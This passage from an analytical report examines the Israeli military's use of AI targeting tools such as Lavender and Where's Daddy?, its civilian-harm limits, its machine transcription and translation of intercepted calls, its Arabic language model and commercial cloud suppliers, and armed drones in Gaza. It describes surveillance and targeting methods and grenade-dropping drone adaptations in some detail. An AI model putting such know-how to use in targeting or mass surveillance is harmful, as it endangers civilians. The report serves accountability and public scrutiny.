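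Hurried reviewers are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave people a simulated flight task. Some had a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. When the computer failed to report an event, its users missed events that people without a computer noticed. When it gave wrong advice, users followed it even though fully reliable instruments showed the advice was wrong.

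*Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) tested people on a task closer to a targeting officer's work. Participants had to identify enemies and civilians in images shown only briefly, then decide whether to kill in a simulation. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants usually reversed their decision, and their accuracy fell substantially.

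These volunteers were not trained analysts, and experience may help. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on an identification task. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among people who knew a little about AI and levelled off among those who knew the most. Unit 8200 has many engineers, so some of its staff may be better than the average volunteer at resisting a wrong suggestion.

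Automation bias explains only part of B.'s account, however, because it occurs when people are supposed to check a machine's output and fail to do so properly. B. said that under the protocol he had to check only the target's sex. Another officer defended this as a sensible use of time, saying that a senior commander was worth investigating, but that for a junior fighter one had to accept the machine's margin of error, including the risk of attacking the wrong person. If that was the policy, training analysts to be more sceptical would have changed little, and the people who approved the protocol would be responsible for the errors.

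B. also defended the system by saying he trusted a statistical mechanism much more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Grief and anger do distort judgement, and everyone in his unit had lost people on 7 October. But the IDF could also have used the slow procedure it had used for commanders before the war, which drew on several kinds of evidence for each person.

### Tracking people to their homes

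To locate the people on Lavender's list, officers copied their names into Where's Daddy? and other tracking programs. The programs followed thousands of people at once and sent an alert when one of them came home. A targeting officer then marked the house for bombing. One source called the method "broad hunting", because officers entered hundreds of names and waited to see whom they could kill.

In the first two weeks, officers entered several thousand people into the tracking system, including Hamas's Nukhba special forces, its anti-tank fighters and everyone who had crossed into Israel on 7 October. One source said that a few weeks later they were tracking everyone Lavender had marked, even some minors. Relatively junior officers could add names. One said that he had added about 1,200 on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen, and that in retrospect it seemed a serious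 decision.

Human Rights Watch confirmed that the IDF uses a tool with this function but could confirm no other technical details. Kingsley describes a similar method but does not name it. Software compared a phone's location with its owner's home address and, when the two roughly matched, flagged and recorded the owner's calls. Arabic-speaking soldiers then listened to the calls to check whether they had found a wanted fighter. In Kingsley's account, people try harder to identify the target than in B.'s.

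A phone's location is an unreliable guide to its owner's location, especially in a war in which people lose phones, share them and run out of electricity. Human Rights Watch considers neither phone-mast data nor GPS accurate enough on its own to locate someone for a precise attack. Location information also goes out of date. In mid-November 2023 the air force tried to kill a money changer linked to Islamic Jihad seven hours after intelligence officers had last checked where he was. He had left, and the strike killed two women, Kingsley reported.

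The IDF would have killed many civilians by bombing targets at home even if the system had identified every target correctly. A., another of +972 Magazine's sources, gave the example of one Hamas member at home with ten other people, most of them usually women and children. If a bomb destroys the house, most of the dead are women and children. The sources said the IDF chose homes partly because people were easier to find there, and that no military activity was taking place in these houses.

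The magazine cites as further evidence United Nations figures showing that 6,120 of the people killed in the first month of the war, more than half the total, belonged to 1,340 families, an average of between four and five per family. Such figures would be expected if the IDF was bombing homes at night. They do not show which strikes began with Lavender or Where's Daddy?, because a family can also die in a strike on a tunnel or a neighbour.

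### How many civilians a strike could put at risk

Before the war, the IDF approved many strikes in Gaza only after officers concluded that no civilians would be hurt. Sometimes officers could risk up to five civilian deaths, and only rarely ten or more. The order of 7 October let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian deaths in each strike, according to Kingsley. A second order, late on 8 October, allowed strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total. Military officials called this limit a precaution to restrict the bombing. The leadership removed it two days later.

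The IDF then tightened the rules. From 5 November, officers needed special permission to endanger more than ten civilians when they attacked a low-ranking fighter who posed no imminent threat to Israeli infantry. By late January 2024, they needed it for nearly all strikes above that number, except those against the most senior Hamas commanders. But mid-ranking officers could still approve most strikes that endangered ten people or fewer, a limit far above the usual one before the war.

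+972 Magazine's sources gave similar figures eight months before Kingsley's report. One said the IDF accepted up to 20 civilian deaths for a junior member, and another said up to 15. B. remembered a limit of 15 that dropped to five after the first week and then rose again. The limit of five made attacks very difficult, B. said, because whole families were at home. These details do not match the orders Kingsley describes, perhaps because units worked under different limits or because B. misremembered. The New York Times is the better source for the formal rules, since its reporters verified the orders with officers who knew their content.

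The limits for strikes on commanders were much higher. Four officers told Kingsley that senior generals or political leaders occasionally approved strikes that would endanger more than 100 civilians. Three of them cited as an example the attack on Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander, which killed at least 125 other people according to an estimate by Airwars, a London group that monitors conflicts. A source told +972 Magazine that the IDF had accepted about 300 civilian deaths to kill another commander, Ayman Nofal. A paramedic at the scene counted 50 to 70 casualties on the first day, and residents kept digging for five days.

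Such limits protect people only if the IDF knows how many are in the building. On 16 November 2023 it bombed a house in the Zeitoun district of Gaza City where 16 members of the Malaka family had lived before the war. By then 52 people were sheltering there, and two surviving brothers told the New York Times that at least 42 died. The IDF said it was aiming at a tunnel, so this was not a Lavender strike. But officers routinely relied on phone-based estimates of what share of each district's residents had left. If 80 per cent had left this district, for example, the formula would have predicted about three people in the house, within even the strictest limit above zero.

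Three intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that the IDF attacked junior members only with unguided bombs, to save expensive ones, and that such a bomb usually destroyed the whole house. The magazine also cites a December 2023 CNN report, based on American intelligence estimates, that about 45 per cent of the air force's munitions in Gaza were unguided. In April 2024 the IDF said that the "clear majority" were precision-guided and that aircraft computers made the others accurate. Guided bombs can also destroy houses. Kingsley describes a guided one-ton bomb that killed an Islamic Jihad commander, Shaldan al-Najjar, and 20 of his relatives on 10 October 2023. When the air force struck his home in 2014, it warned his neighbours first, and nobody died.

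In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, an opinion essay in +972 Magazine, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that Israel's leaders intended mass killing from the start and that AI gave them the means. He cites the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth's account of a cabinet meeting two days into the war. When the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, said that the air force had struck 1,500 targets, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000. Halevi replied that the IDF did not have that many approved targets.

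The sequence of events supports Ben Daniel's view that the demand for targets came first. The IDF widened the range of targets and raised the civilian limit two weeks before it reportedly let officers adopt Lavender's lists without checking them. His other claim, that the killing was possible "only" through AI, is harder to show. The air force bombed heavily in those two weeks, and E., one of the magazine's sources, said the mass bombing of junior members happened only in the first week or two, which would mean it ended at about the time the IDF approved the lists. Another source said officers did not start tracking everyone on the lists until ground troops entered Gaza at the end of October. The two statements are hard to reconcile, and without knowing how long the practice lasted, nobody can work out from the 37,000 names how many people died because of it.

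### The IDF's reply

The IDF told the Guardian in April 2024 that Lavender "is not a system, but simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, so that analysts have up-to-date information on members of terrorist organisations. It said the database is not a list of confirmed members whom it may attack, and denied using AI to pick out members of terrorist groups or predict who belongs to one. According to the IDF, analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the IDF's own directives.

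In the statement, the IDF also said that its procedures require a separate assessment of the military advantage and expected civilian harm for each target, and that it does not carry out a strike if the harm would be excessive. It said commanders have to judge this from what they know before the strike, not from the result. It also said that members of an armed group's military wing are lawful targets and that its legal policy on this had not changed during the war. It rejected outright the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

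On its page about data technologies, the IDF calls Lavender a "general-purpose database" and says it regularly updates and verifies the data. Officers may not treat a person as a target solely because Lavender includes him. The IDF also says that its data tools reduce errors by making relevant sources easier for analysts to find, and that they create no intelligence an analyst could not otherwise obtain.

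In December 2024 the IDF acknowledged to the New York Times that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October. This is consistent with its April statement about who is a lawful target, because the new rules concerned how many civilians officers could endanger to kill a target. The IDF told the newspaper that its methods had always followed the law, and that the scale of Hamas's attack, its tunnels and its practice of hiding among civilians affected how the rules applied.

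### New testimony in 2025 and 2026

In August 2025 the Guardian and its Israeli partners reported on a classified Military Intelligence database that named about 47,600 people as members of the military wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. By May 2025 it listed 8,900 of them as dead or probably dead, when Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths. Named fighters were therefore about 17 per cent of the dead. The real share of fighters could be higher, because the IDF would not have identified every fighter it killed. The IDF said the figures were incorrect. Whatever this database's connection to Lavender, its length makes it more believable that the IDF had a list of 37,000 suspects in 2023.

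The largest new body of testimony came from *NAZA*, a documentary by Abraham and Rachel Szor released in September 2026, two days after Zamir announced the new branch. Its title is the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. The directors explain in +972 Magazine's *‘NAZA’* (2026) that they interviewed 24 soldiers over three years, most of them intelligence officers and all anonymous. Some of the testimony had appeared in the directors' earlier investigations, so the film is not a fully independent check on the 2024 article.

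In *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film*, a Reuters report, Balmer (2026) describes officers' accounts in the film of how people were found at home. The officers said the system used data from thousands of hacked phones, and that if a child's phone picked up the words "daddy's home", the IDF needed nothing more to launch an air strike. Kingsley's sources had also described officers hacking phones to hear who was near a target, but as the most careful way of protecting civilians. An officer listening through the same microphone could learn that children were in the house or simply that the target had arrived.

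The IDF responded on 11 September that nobody could verify who the witnesses were or whether they had served, and that only people select targets and approve strikes. *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (Ben Kimon, 2026) reports the longer answer it gave on 1 October. The IDF said it had never approved a strike expected to kill 500 civilians "or anything close to that number". It also denied that its directives had ever automatically authorised endangering a fixed number of civilians, such as 20 for a junior member.

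The IDF added that the witnesses usually knew only the first, intelligence stage of targeting and were guessing about the rest. That is a reasonable objection when an intelligence officer talks about national strategy or the motives of generals, but it is weaker against A. and B. in the 2024 investigation, who had both served in a target operation room.

### Where the two accounts conflict

The dispute over whether Lavender is a "system" or a "database" matters less than it seems, since even an ordinary database becomes a target list if a unit attacks people for being in it. Sixteen soldiers and officials told the New York Times about Israeli databases, including Lavender, that list suspected fighters' phone numbers and home addresses. That is close to the IDF's own description. Lavender could be both if a scoring program supplied some of the names and a database stored them.

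The IDF's denial that it uses AI to predict whether someone is a terrorist is harder to accept. Colonel Yoav had described such a tool in his lecture a year earlier and praised its results in the 2021 fighting. The IDF did not explain this discrepancy in its statement. Perhaps it no longer used the tool in April 2024, or it does not regard a ranking as a prediction.

The best evidence on how carefully officers checked each name comes from the New York Times. At least eight officers told the paper that the checks varied from unit to unit. Some officers confirmed a person as a fighter only after overhearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing. In other units, three officers said, a listing by Lavender was enough. The IDF replied that this was never its policy and that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone, but +972 Magazine's sources say the approval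 to rely on it came from above. Some units probably did skip the checks, since officers told two separate news organisations so, but how many did, and on whose orders, remains disputed.

The two sides may disagree less about the civilian limits. A limit of 20 does not require an officer to accept 20 deaths, and the IDF can truthfully say that its directives still required a separate assessment for each strike. But if a mid-ranking officer can approve any strike up to the limit without asking a superior, the quality of the assessment depends on that officer. A. said that in practice nobody weighed the expected deaths against the value of the target.

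The IDF could settle much of this from its own records, which should show when officers opened and approved a file and which other sources they consulted. The IDF said in October 2026 that its assessments after strikes had led to reviews of hundreds of incidents. If it published how officers had identified the target in each incident, outsiders could begin to estimate how often Lavender was wrong. But eleven officers told Kingsley that the military rarely tried to count the civilians it had killed, even when it reviewed a strike.

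## Intercepted communications, language models and commercial cloud services

The most careful officers in the New York Times's account accepted a man as a fighter only after overhearing him talk about his role in Hamas. That check depends on understanding the call correctly. Software may transcribe, translate and search the recording before an analyst reads it, and each step can distort the speaker's meaning. American companies supplied much of this software and many of the servers it runs on.

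### From a phone call to an intelligence report

Unit 8200 used to store the calls of tens of thousands of Palestinians whom it considered suspects. After 2021 it began to store the calls of millions, according to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian from August 2025. Several Israeli sources said the project's goal was "a million calls an hour". If the average call lasted two minutes, each hour's calls would contain about 33,000 hours of speech, and Unit 8200 would need about 33,000 people listening at all times to keep up. Software therefore has to go through the calls first and select the ones that people review.

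An intelligence officer who works with these systems told the Associated Press that the IDF uses Azure, Microsoft's rented cloud storage and computing service, to compile, transcribe and translate calls, texts and audio messages gathered through mass surveillance (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025, *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions*). He said he can then search the text for passages where one person gives another directions, for example, and compare them with the IDF's own targeting systems to pinpoint a location.

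Errors can enter at the first step, when software transcribes the audio. Such programs usually work best in English. OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, has acknowledged that its transcription model Whisper can add sentences that nobody spoke, including violent ones. The Associated Press found that the IDF made heavy use of transcription tools and OpenAI models, but the AP could not determine which ones, so it is not certain that Whisper ever processed an intercepted call. This fault would be dangerous in any program used for this work, because an invented threat looks the same in a transcript as a real one. An analyst has to check the audio to notice the error, which officers said takes an extra step.

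Translation software also makes mistakes. An intelligence officer told the Associated Press that the Arabic word for the grip on a rocket-propelled grenade launcher also means "payment". In one case the software chose the wrong meaning, and the person checking the translation missed it at first. The officer happened to be there and caught the mistake, which could have put people who were talking about payments on target lists. He said he had also seen targeting mistakes based on wrong translations from Arabic to Hebrew, but the Associated Press does not report whether anybody died because of them.

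Even a correct translation can mislead when software searches or sorts it, as in the confusion between real watermelons and Hamas's code word for a bomb. Unit 8200 built a system called "noisy message", which rates Palestinians' text messages by how dangerous they seem. In 2021 the IDF wrote that it was using AI to analyse the emotional tone of communications. Experts have found that tone analysis can miss slang and jargon. A joke or a burst of anger might therefore get a high rating, and an analyst who sees only the rating would not know why.

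The last step is to attach the material to a person. The same officer found an Excel spreadsheet titled "finals" in the files of several people in Gaza. It was an exam list naming at least 1,000 high school students, and the only incriminating item in those files. He said that if he had not noticed, the IDF could have wrongly flagged them as potential militants.

The IDF said that an Arabic-speaking officer must review any translated call or other intelligence used to identify a target. This is the right safeguard, because only someone who knows Arabic can catch a mistake like "payment". But in that case the reviewer nearly let it through, and the officer worried that colleagues under 20, pressed to find targets quickly, would jump to conclusions. The Washington Post reported that Unit 8200 had also cut its Arabic specialists under Yossi Sariel, who had predicted in his book that technology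 could replace 80 per cent of foreign-language intelligence analysts within five years.

### A language model trained on private conversations

In March 2025, +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, another joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, revealed that Unit 8200 was building a large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT. Such a model learns from huge amounts of text to predict which words come next, and can then translate, summarise and answer questions. Three Israeli security sources confirmed the project. Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, an intelligence officer who presented himself as its leader, had described it at a conference in Tel Aviv in 2024, but few people noticed.

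Sayedoff said the IDF set up a team when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Its members imagined AI agents that would replace all intelligence officers, read all Israeli intelligence every five minutes and predict the next terrorist. They made little progress at first. OpenAI refused to give Unit 8200 direct access to its model or let the unit run it on an internal, offline network. The unit also needed a model that could handle what Sayedoff called "the dialects that hate us", but existing models handled only the standard Arabic of books and news.

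After 7 October, specialists from Google, Meta and Microsoft joined the unit as reservists and brought the expertise it had lacked. Google said that its employees' reserve duty "is not connected to Google", and Meta and Microsoft declined to comment. Ori Goshen, co-chief executive of the Israeli language model company AI21 Labs, confirmed that some of his employees had worked on the project during reserve duty.

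One source said the model was trained on 100 billion words of Arabic, partly from surveillance. Transcripts of everyday speech hardly exist online, so calls with no intelligence value became useful for training. A security source gave the example of someone phoning a friend to say he is waiting outside the school, and said that "for a model like this, it's gold". Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch objected that the IDF was taking personal information from people not suspected of any crime to train a tool that might later help make them suspects.

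At 150 words a minute, 100 billion words would take about 11 million hours to speak. Some of the text must have come from messages and other written sources, but people could not have transcribed even a tenth of that much speech by hand, so much of the training text was probably transcribed by software. If the software regularly transcribed a word incorrectly, the language model would have learned the mistake as normal usage.

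Goshen was the most open about errors among those with a link to the project. He said that officers could ask such a model whether two people had ever met, or whether someone had ever committed a particular act, but that its answers often make no sense. Engineers call this "hallucination", and it is harder to catch than a bad search result. An analyst who gets an irrelevant recording from a search can hear that it is irrelevant. A chatbot might instead reply that two men met in March because it has confused one of them with a cousin of the same name, and the analyst cannot check the answer unless the chatbot also provides the recordings behind it. Campbell added that people who did not build such tools tend to trust them more than those who did.

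+972 Magazine reported that the model was still in training in the second half of 2024 and did not know whether the IDF had begun to use it. *Israel's A.I. Experiments in Gaza War Raise Ethical Concerns*, an April 2025 New York Times article by Sheera Frenkel and Natan Odenheimer, reported that the IDF had, drawing on interviews with nine anonymous American and Israeli defence officials. Officers said that after Israel killed Hassan Nasrallah in September 2024, a chatbot built on an Arabic model analysed reactions across the Arab world and distinguished between Lebanese dialects. It sometimes failed on modern slang and on English words in Arabic spelling, so officers who knew the dialects had to correct it. It also returned pictures of pipes when it should have found guns. The officers still thought that it made research much faster. Such errors matter less in gauging public opinion, where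 a few misread posts hardly change the overall picture, than in compiling a file on one person, which a single misread message can change.

In the West Bank, the IDF was already using smaller language models to transcribe, translate and sort intercepted material. Sources said the models picked out people who expressed anger at the occupation or a wish to attack soldiers or settlers. Commanders could read the results in Hebrew without knowing Arabic or waiting for Unit 8200's language centres. They chose people to arrest from growing lists. The IDF's rule about Arabic-speaking reviewers concerns targets, and it is unclear whether it covers these arrests.

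The sources worried more about scale than accuracy. A vague suspicion is often enough for administrative detention, which lets Israel hold a Palestinian for six months at a time without charge, on secret evidence. One source said some commanders wanted 100 arrests in a month. Under such a commander, someone who had cursed the army on the phone could be arrested even if the call was translated perfectly. The IDF Spokesperson did not answer specific questions, but said that professionals lead "a rigorous process" in any use of such tools to make the intelligence as accurate as possible.

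### The strike on Ibrahim Biari

Frenkel and Odenheimer also reported that in late October 2023 Israeli intelligence tried using the sound of intercepted calls to find Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander in northern Gaza. It held him partly responsible for the 7 October attack and believed he was in the tunnels. Three Israeli and American officials said that Unit 8200 had a tool for locating callers that was about ten years old and that the unit had never used in battle. Engineers quickly added AI to it. Officers listened to Biari's calls, and the tool gave an approximate location.

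On 31 October the air force bombed that area, in the crowded Jabalia refugee camp. Airwars (2023) puts the number of civilians killed at 126 to 143, including 69 children, and identified at least 116 victims by name. The lower figure is cautious because Airwars counted only two deaths when a source wrote that a man had died with "his whole family", and left out the 120 people whom Hamas officials reported missing two days later.

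The IDF said it had killed Biari and scores of other militants. Its spokesman Richard Hecht acknowledged that the military knew civilians were in the area and called their deaths a "tragedy of war". Another spokesman, Daniel Hagari, said that an underground Hamas installation had collapsed and brought down the buildings around it. In 2025, the IDF told the New York Times that it was still investigating the strike and could not discuss particular technologies. It said it was committed to using data tools lawfully and responsibly.

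When a target is underground in a refugee camp, an attacker who knows only his approximate location needs larger bombs, or more of them, to be sure of hitting him. Munitions experts told the Guardian that the IDF used 2,000-pound bunker busters. But the tool's imprecision is probably not the main reason so many people died. A more precise tool might have allowed a smaller strike, but officers had separately told the New York Times that this was one of the strikes that senior leaders approved although it would endanger more than 100 civilians.

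### Facial recognition

After the October attack, the IDF put cameras at temporary checkpoints between northern and southern Gaza and linked them to a facial recognition program, Frenkel and Odenheimer reported. The program had trouble recognizing partly hidden faces. Two intelligence officers said soldiers arrested and interrogated Palestinians whom it had wrongly flagged.

The best-known case involved a different kind of mistake. In November 2023, soldiers picked the poet Mosab Abu Toha out of a crowd as he tried to leave Gaza with his family, and called him by his full name. Frenkel reported in the New York Times in March 2024 that cameras had matched his face to an entry on a list of wanted people. The soldiers blindfolded and interrogated him, then released him two days later and told him it had been a mistake. The IDF said at the time that it had questioned him because of intelligence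 about contacts between civilians and terrorist organisations. Because the program had recognised him correctly, preventing the mistake would have required someone to check why he was on the list, rather than a sharper camera.

An officer told the Washington Post that, for air strikes, the IDF obtained live photographs of people in their homes, by a method he would not describe, and used software to compare them with pictures of Hamas members in the Lavender database. The matches seemed accurate, but some soldiers worried that nobody was checking whether the man in the picture was still an active member.

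### What the American companies supplied

The IDF could not have processed so much material on its own equipment. Colonel Racheli Dembinsky, who commanded its main computing centre, said in a 2024 presentation that the war had strained the military's servers and made it rely more on outside suppliers. The logos of Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services appeared on the screen behind her.

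The Associated Press measured this reliance using internal company data and documents, and interviewed 14 current and former employees of Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. In March 2024 the IDF used almost 200 times as much Microsoft and OpenAI artificial intelligence as it had just before the war. By July 2024 the data it kept on Microsoft's servers had doubled to more than 13.6 petabytes, or 13,600 terabytes. The 200-fold increase was a peak, and without the starting amount it could mean either a vast operation or rapid growth in a small one. The storage figure is easier to interpret because it gives a total.

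A three-year contract that began in 2021, worth $133 million, made Israel's Defense Ministry Microsoft's second-largest military customer after the United States. The IDF held at least 635 Microsoft subscriptions, some under the name "8200". About two weeks after the Hamas attack, someone at Unit 8200's base asked Microsoft to postpone maintenance for the rest of the year, because an outage could affect "life-saving systems".

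The IDF bought OpenAI's models through Azure, which got around the company's earlier refusal to deal with Unit 8200 directly. OpenAI said it had no partnership with Israel's military and that its policies forbid customers to use its products to develop weapons or harm people. But in early 2024 it had dropped its ban on military use and begun to allow some national security work. The IDF would not answer detailed questions about commercial AI. It said its tools produce targets faster "but not at the expense of accuracy" and had often reduced civilian casualties.

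Google and Amazon supply the IDF under Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract from 2021 that covers Israeli government bodies in general, not just the military. Google said that it develops AI responsibly, in a way that "protects people" and supports national security, and Amazon declined to comment. In 2024 Google fired Emaan Haseem, a software engineer, and about 50 others over a protest that it said had disrupted work. Haseem said her team had tested a "sovereign cloud", a set of isolated servers where even Google could not see or track what the customer stored. She learned from the press that Google was building one for Israel. Google did not say whether it was building such a cloud for the IDF.

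Microsoft declined to comment in February 2025. In May it published a statement that, according to Fortune, seems to have been its first public acknowledgement of its wartime role. The company confirmed that it sold the Defense Ministry software, cloud services and AI, including translation. It had also given Israel limited emergency help to find hostages after 7 October, approving some requests and refusing others. It said it had found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza. But Microsoft (2025) acknowledged that it cannot see what customers do on their own servers or what the ministry does in clouds run by other companies, so its finding leaves out much of the process that leads from a translated call to an air strike.

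### The calls in Microsoft's cloud

The August 2025 investigation drew on 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources and on internal Microsoft documents leaked to the Guardian. The sources said Sariel met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, near Seattle in late 2021 and won his support for a separate area of Azure for Unit 8200. By July 2025 the IDF had about 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands. That much space would hold roughly 200 million hours of audio, but other units also stored data there, so the figure is an upper limit for the calls at that site. If Unit 8200 stored a million two-minute calls an hour, it would fill that space in about 250 days.

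Three Israeli intelligence sources said officers had used the archive to plan lethal air strikes in Gaza. Others insisted that it had saved Israeli lives by exposing planned attacks. An officer who had served in the West Bank said that when soldiers wanted to arrest someone without a good enough reason, they found "the excuse" there. All of these accounts could be true, because an archive of everybody's calls will contain evidence of some real plots as well as compromising information about almost anyone.

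Microsoft replied that it had worked with Unit 8200 on cybersecurity and had never known of any surveillance of civilians. It said Nadella had attended only ten minutes of the meeting. An intelligence source doubted that Microsoft's Israeli managers were unaware of the surveillance, since they knew that the unit had run out of space and that the files were audio. The IDF first said that legally supervised agreements govern its work with companies. After publication, it denied that Microsoft was helping or had ever helped it store or process data.

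Microsoft's own findings contradict that last claim. The company hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate, and on 25 September 2025 its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the review had found evidence for parts of the Guardian's report, including the Israeli Defense Ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith announced in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025) that Microsoft had therefore disabled certain subscriptions belonging to a unit of the ministry. The investigators read Microsoft's business records but did not open the stored files, out of respect for customer privacy. Their findings support the claim that the IDF kept a large amount of data in Azure, but the claim about air strikes still rests only on the three sources.

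### Where the data went

Unit 8200 seems to have acted before Microsoft did. It moved the calls out of the Netherlands within days of the August article and planned to put them on Amazon Web Services, according to a Guardian report excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Neither the IDF nor Amazon responded to the newspaper. In 2022 Israel's Justice Ministry had warned that storing data abroad was risky because foreign courts might restrict cloud services to Israel under human rights laws, and had mentioned a planned Dutch law. Microsoft interrupted the project under its own terms of service, without a court order.

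Microsoft cut off only a narrow set of services and continued to sell the ministry others. In a letter published by Human Rights Watch (2025) in October, several rights groups asked the company to suspend all business that contributed to abuses by the Israeli military. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported in May 2026 that investigators from headquarters had examined other military units' use of Azure and whether the Israeli branch had been open about it. The branch's head, Alon Haimovich, and several managers left, and Microsoft France took over temporarily. Ynetnews' *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?* also attributed Haimovich's departure to the review. Microsoft declined to comment on Globes' account.

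Microsoft closed the investigation in June 2026. In its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the company repeated the September findings and promised stricter checks before it signs national security contracts, a new channel for employees' concerns and a review of how it handles security clearances outside the United States. It did not say what prompted the review, which may be a response to concern, reported by Globes, that the Israeli branch had not been fully open with headquarters about the ministry's use of Microsoft's systems. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* noted that the summary does not mention the departures in Israel. Microsoft also wrote that it still provides the ministry with cloud and AI services, including translation.

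The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* reported in October 2026 that the restrictions were complicating the American prosecution of Mahmoud al-Muhtadi, a man from Gaza accused of taking part in the 7 October attack. He had asked the court to stop the authentication of six recordings that prosecutors want to use against him.

The available evidence suggests that the IDF still relies on commercial clouds for this work rather than its own infrastructure. It did build its language model for an internal network, and one source thought that buying servers would have been much cheaper than Azure from the start. But in May 2026 Globes cited estimates that defence computing units had moved a significant part of their cloud systems to Amazon and Google, leaving Microsoft mainly with simple products such as office software. The Defense Ministry's contract with Microsoft is up for renewal at the end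 of 2026, and both sides reportedly want to continue on a smaller scale.

Amazon and Google, the IDF's new suppliers, offer it two advantages over Microsoft. Under Nimbus they promised to set up data centres in Israel, which keeps the data away from Dutch or other European regulators. Their contracts are also believed to make it hard for them to end the service on their own initiative. The IDF still depends on American companies, but these may find it harder than Microsoft did to withdraw if employees or journalists object to what the IDF stores.

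## Drones and ground robots in Gaza

Israeli troops took drones and robots into Gaza's streets and tunnels. These machines were often much simpler than the Gospel and Lavender, which run on servers far from the fighting, and some began as ordinary camera drones. They are also closer to what Zamir talked about in Haifa. In its article on the new branch, L'Orient Today cited the drones and explosive-laden vehicles that Israel was already using in Gaza and Lebanon.

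| Machine | Main use in Gaza | Who controls it | What software does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scouting quadcopter | Looking into buildings before troops enter | A soldier nearby, with a joystick | Keeps the drone steady |
| Armed quadcopter | Dropping grenades or firing a gun | One to three soldiers nearby | Keeps the drone steady and, on some gun models, helps to aim |
| Larger drone, such as the Hermes 450 | Long surveillance flights and missile strikes | A trained crew, usually far from the front | Flies set routes and keeps the camera on a moving object |
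| Unmanned bulldozer | Opening routes and demolishing buildings | A remote driver | Helps with navigation, according to industry accounts |
| Explosive carrier | Demolishing buildings and setting off booby traps | Soldiers who drive it remotely or tow it into place | Little beyond the remote control |

In every report on the drones and ground robots, a person decides what to attack or demolish.

### From camera drones to grenade droppers

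Hamas used explosive drones in its attack on 7 October 2023. Soldiers told +972 Magazine and Local Call, for an investigation published in July 2025, that Israeli ground forces had almost no cheap drones, so units asked the public to donate them. One company of soldiers raised about 500,000 shekels ($150,000) and spent part of the money on drones. The most common model, the EVO from the Chinese manufacturer Autel, costs about $3,000. The IDF later ordered thousands of Chinese-made drones itself.

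Brig. Gen. (res.) Shuki Ribak, who headed operational planning at the IDF's Southern Command during the war, gave a similar account in The Jerusalem Post's *From soldiers to robots*. He said that the IDF "was not ready for the last war" and that soldiers bought much of its early equipment themselves or got it from donors. The IDF's wartime use of small drones therefore came more from improvisation by infantry units than from a General Staff plan.

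At first, troops used the drones to scan buildings before entering. A soldier can fly one to a window and use its camera to look for gunmen or tripwires from outside. Some manufacturers also make drones for flying indoors. Arab News' *How Israel's use of AI in Gaza has transformed warfare* (2025) shows one such model from the Israeli company XTEND. Satellite navigation works badly indoors and not at all in tunnels, so a drone there needs its own cameras and sensors to hold its position, or a pilot who keeps correcting its drift. Automated position control helps the drone avoid walls but does not affect whom it harms.

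The IDF then gave units an attachment that soldiers call an "iron ball", which holds a hand grenade and drops it when the pilot presses a button. By July 2025, most IDF companies in Gaza were using drones armed this way, according to +972 Magazine. For the price of one Hermes 450, about $2 million, the IDF could buy more than 600 EVOs. Unlike an air strike, an attack with these drones did not need approval from a strike command centre. L., who served in Gaza in 2024, said infantry could suddenly use far more firepower, and much more easily.

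### Grenades and unmarked lines

The investigation draws on accounts from seven soldiers and officers who served in Gaza. They said that troops often used the drones against civilians, to drive them out of areas the IDF wanted empty or keep them from returning. S., who coordinated drone attacks in Rafah, said that his battalion killed about one person a day over nearly 100 days. He said the dead were unarmed, apart from one person with a knife and one encounter with armed fighters.

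The reporters also read the battalion commander's daily reports, which confirm dozens of drone strikes but list all the dead as "terrorists". Troops did not collect the bodies because they were too far away, so the battalion had little basis for that label. S. based his account on the drone footage and on the fact that nobody found weapons near the dead. He could have been wrong about some of the dead, but his account explains better than the reports why people kept walking towards the ruins of their neighbourhood.

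Several soldiers described an unmarked line that people could be killed for crossing. Two of them said the IDF expected Palestinians to learn where it was "through blood". S. said that walking too fast was suspicious because it meant the person was fleeing, and walking too slowly because it meant he was pretending to be calm. Critics of Lavender worry that it adds up weak signs into a score, but the soldiers here judged equally weak signs by eye, without an algorithm.

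Drones also made the forbidden areas larger. Before drones, soldiers could enforce a boundary only as far as their guns reached. Y., who served in Rafah, said that a drone 200 metres up can see three to four kilometres in every direction. If a rifle is effective at 500 metres and a drone patrols out to three kilometres, the same post can cover 36 times as much ground. People at that distance can hardly threaten the post, so killing them is harder to justify as self-defence.

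Better cameras would not have prevented all of these deaths. S. said soldiers shot people who had stepped about 20 metres into the zone to pick up clothes from the rubble of a house, even though the soldiers could see what they were doing. A boy entered another forbidden area, and soldiers who said they had seen him talking to people dropped a grenade on him.

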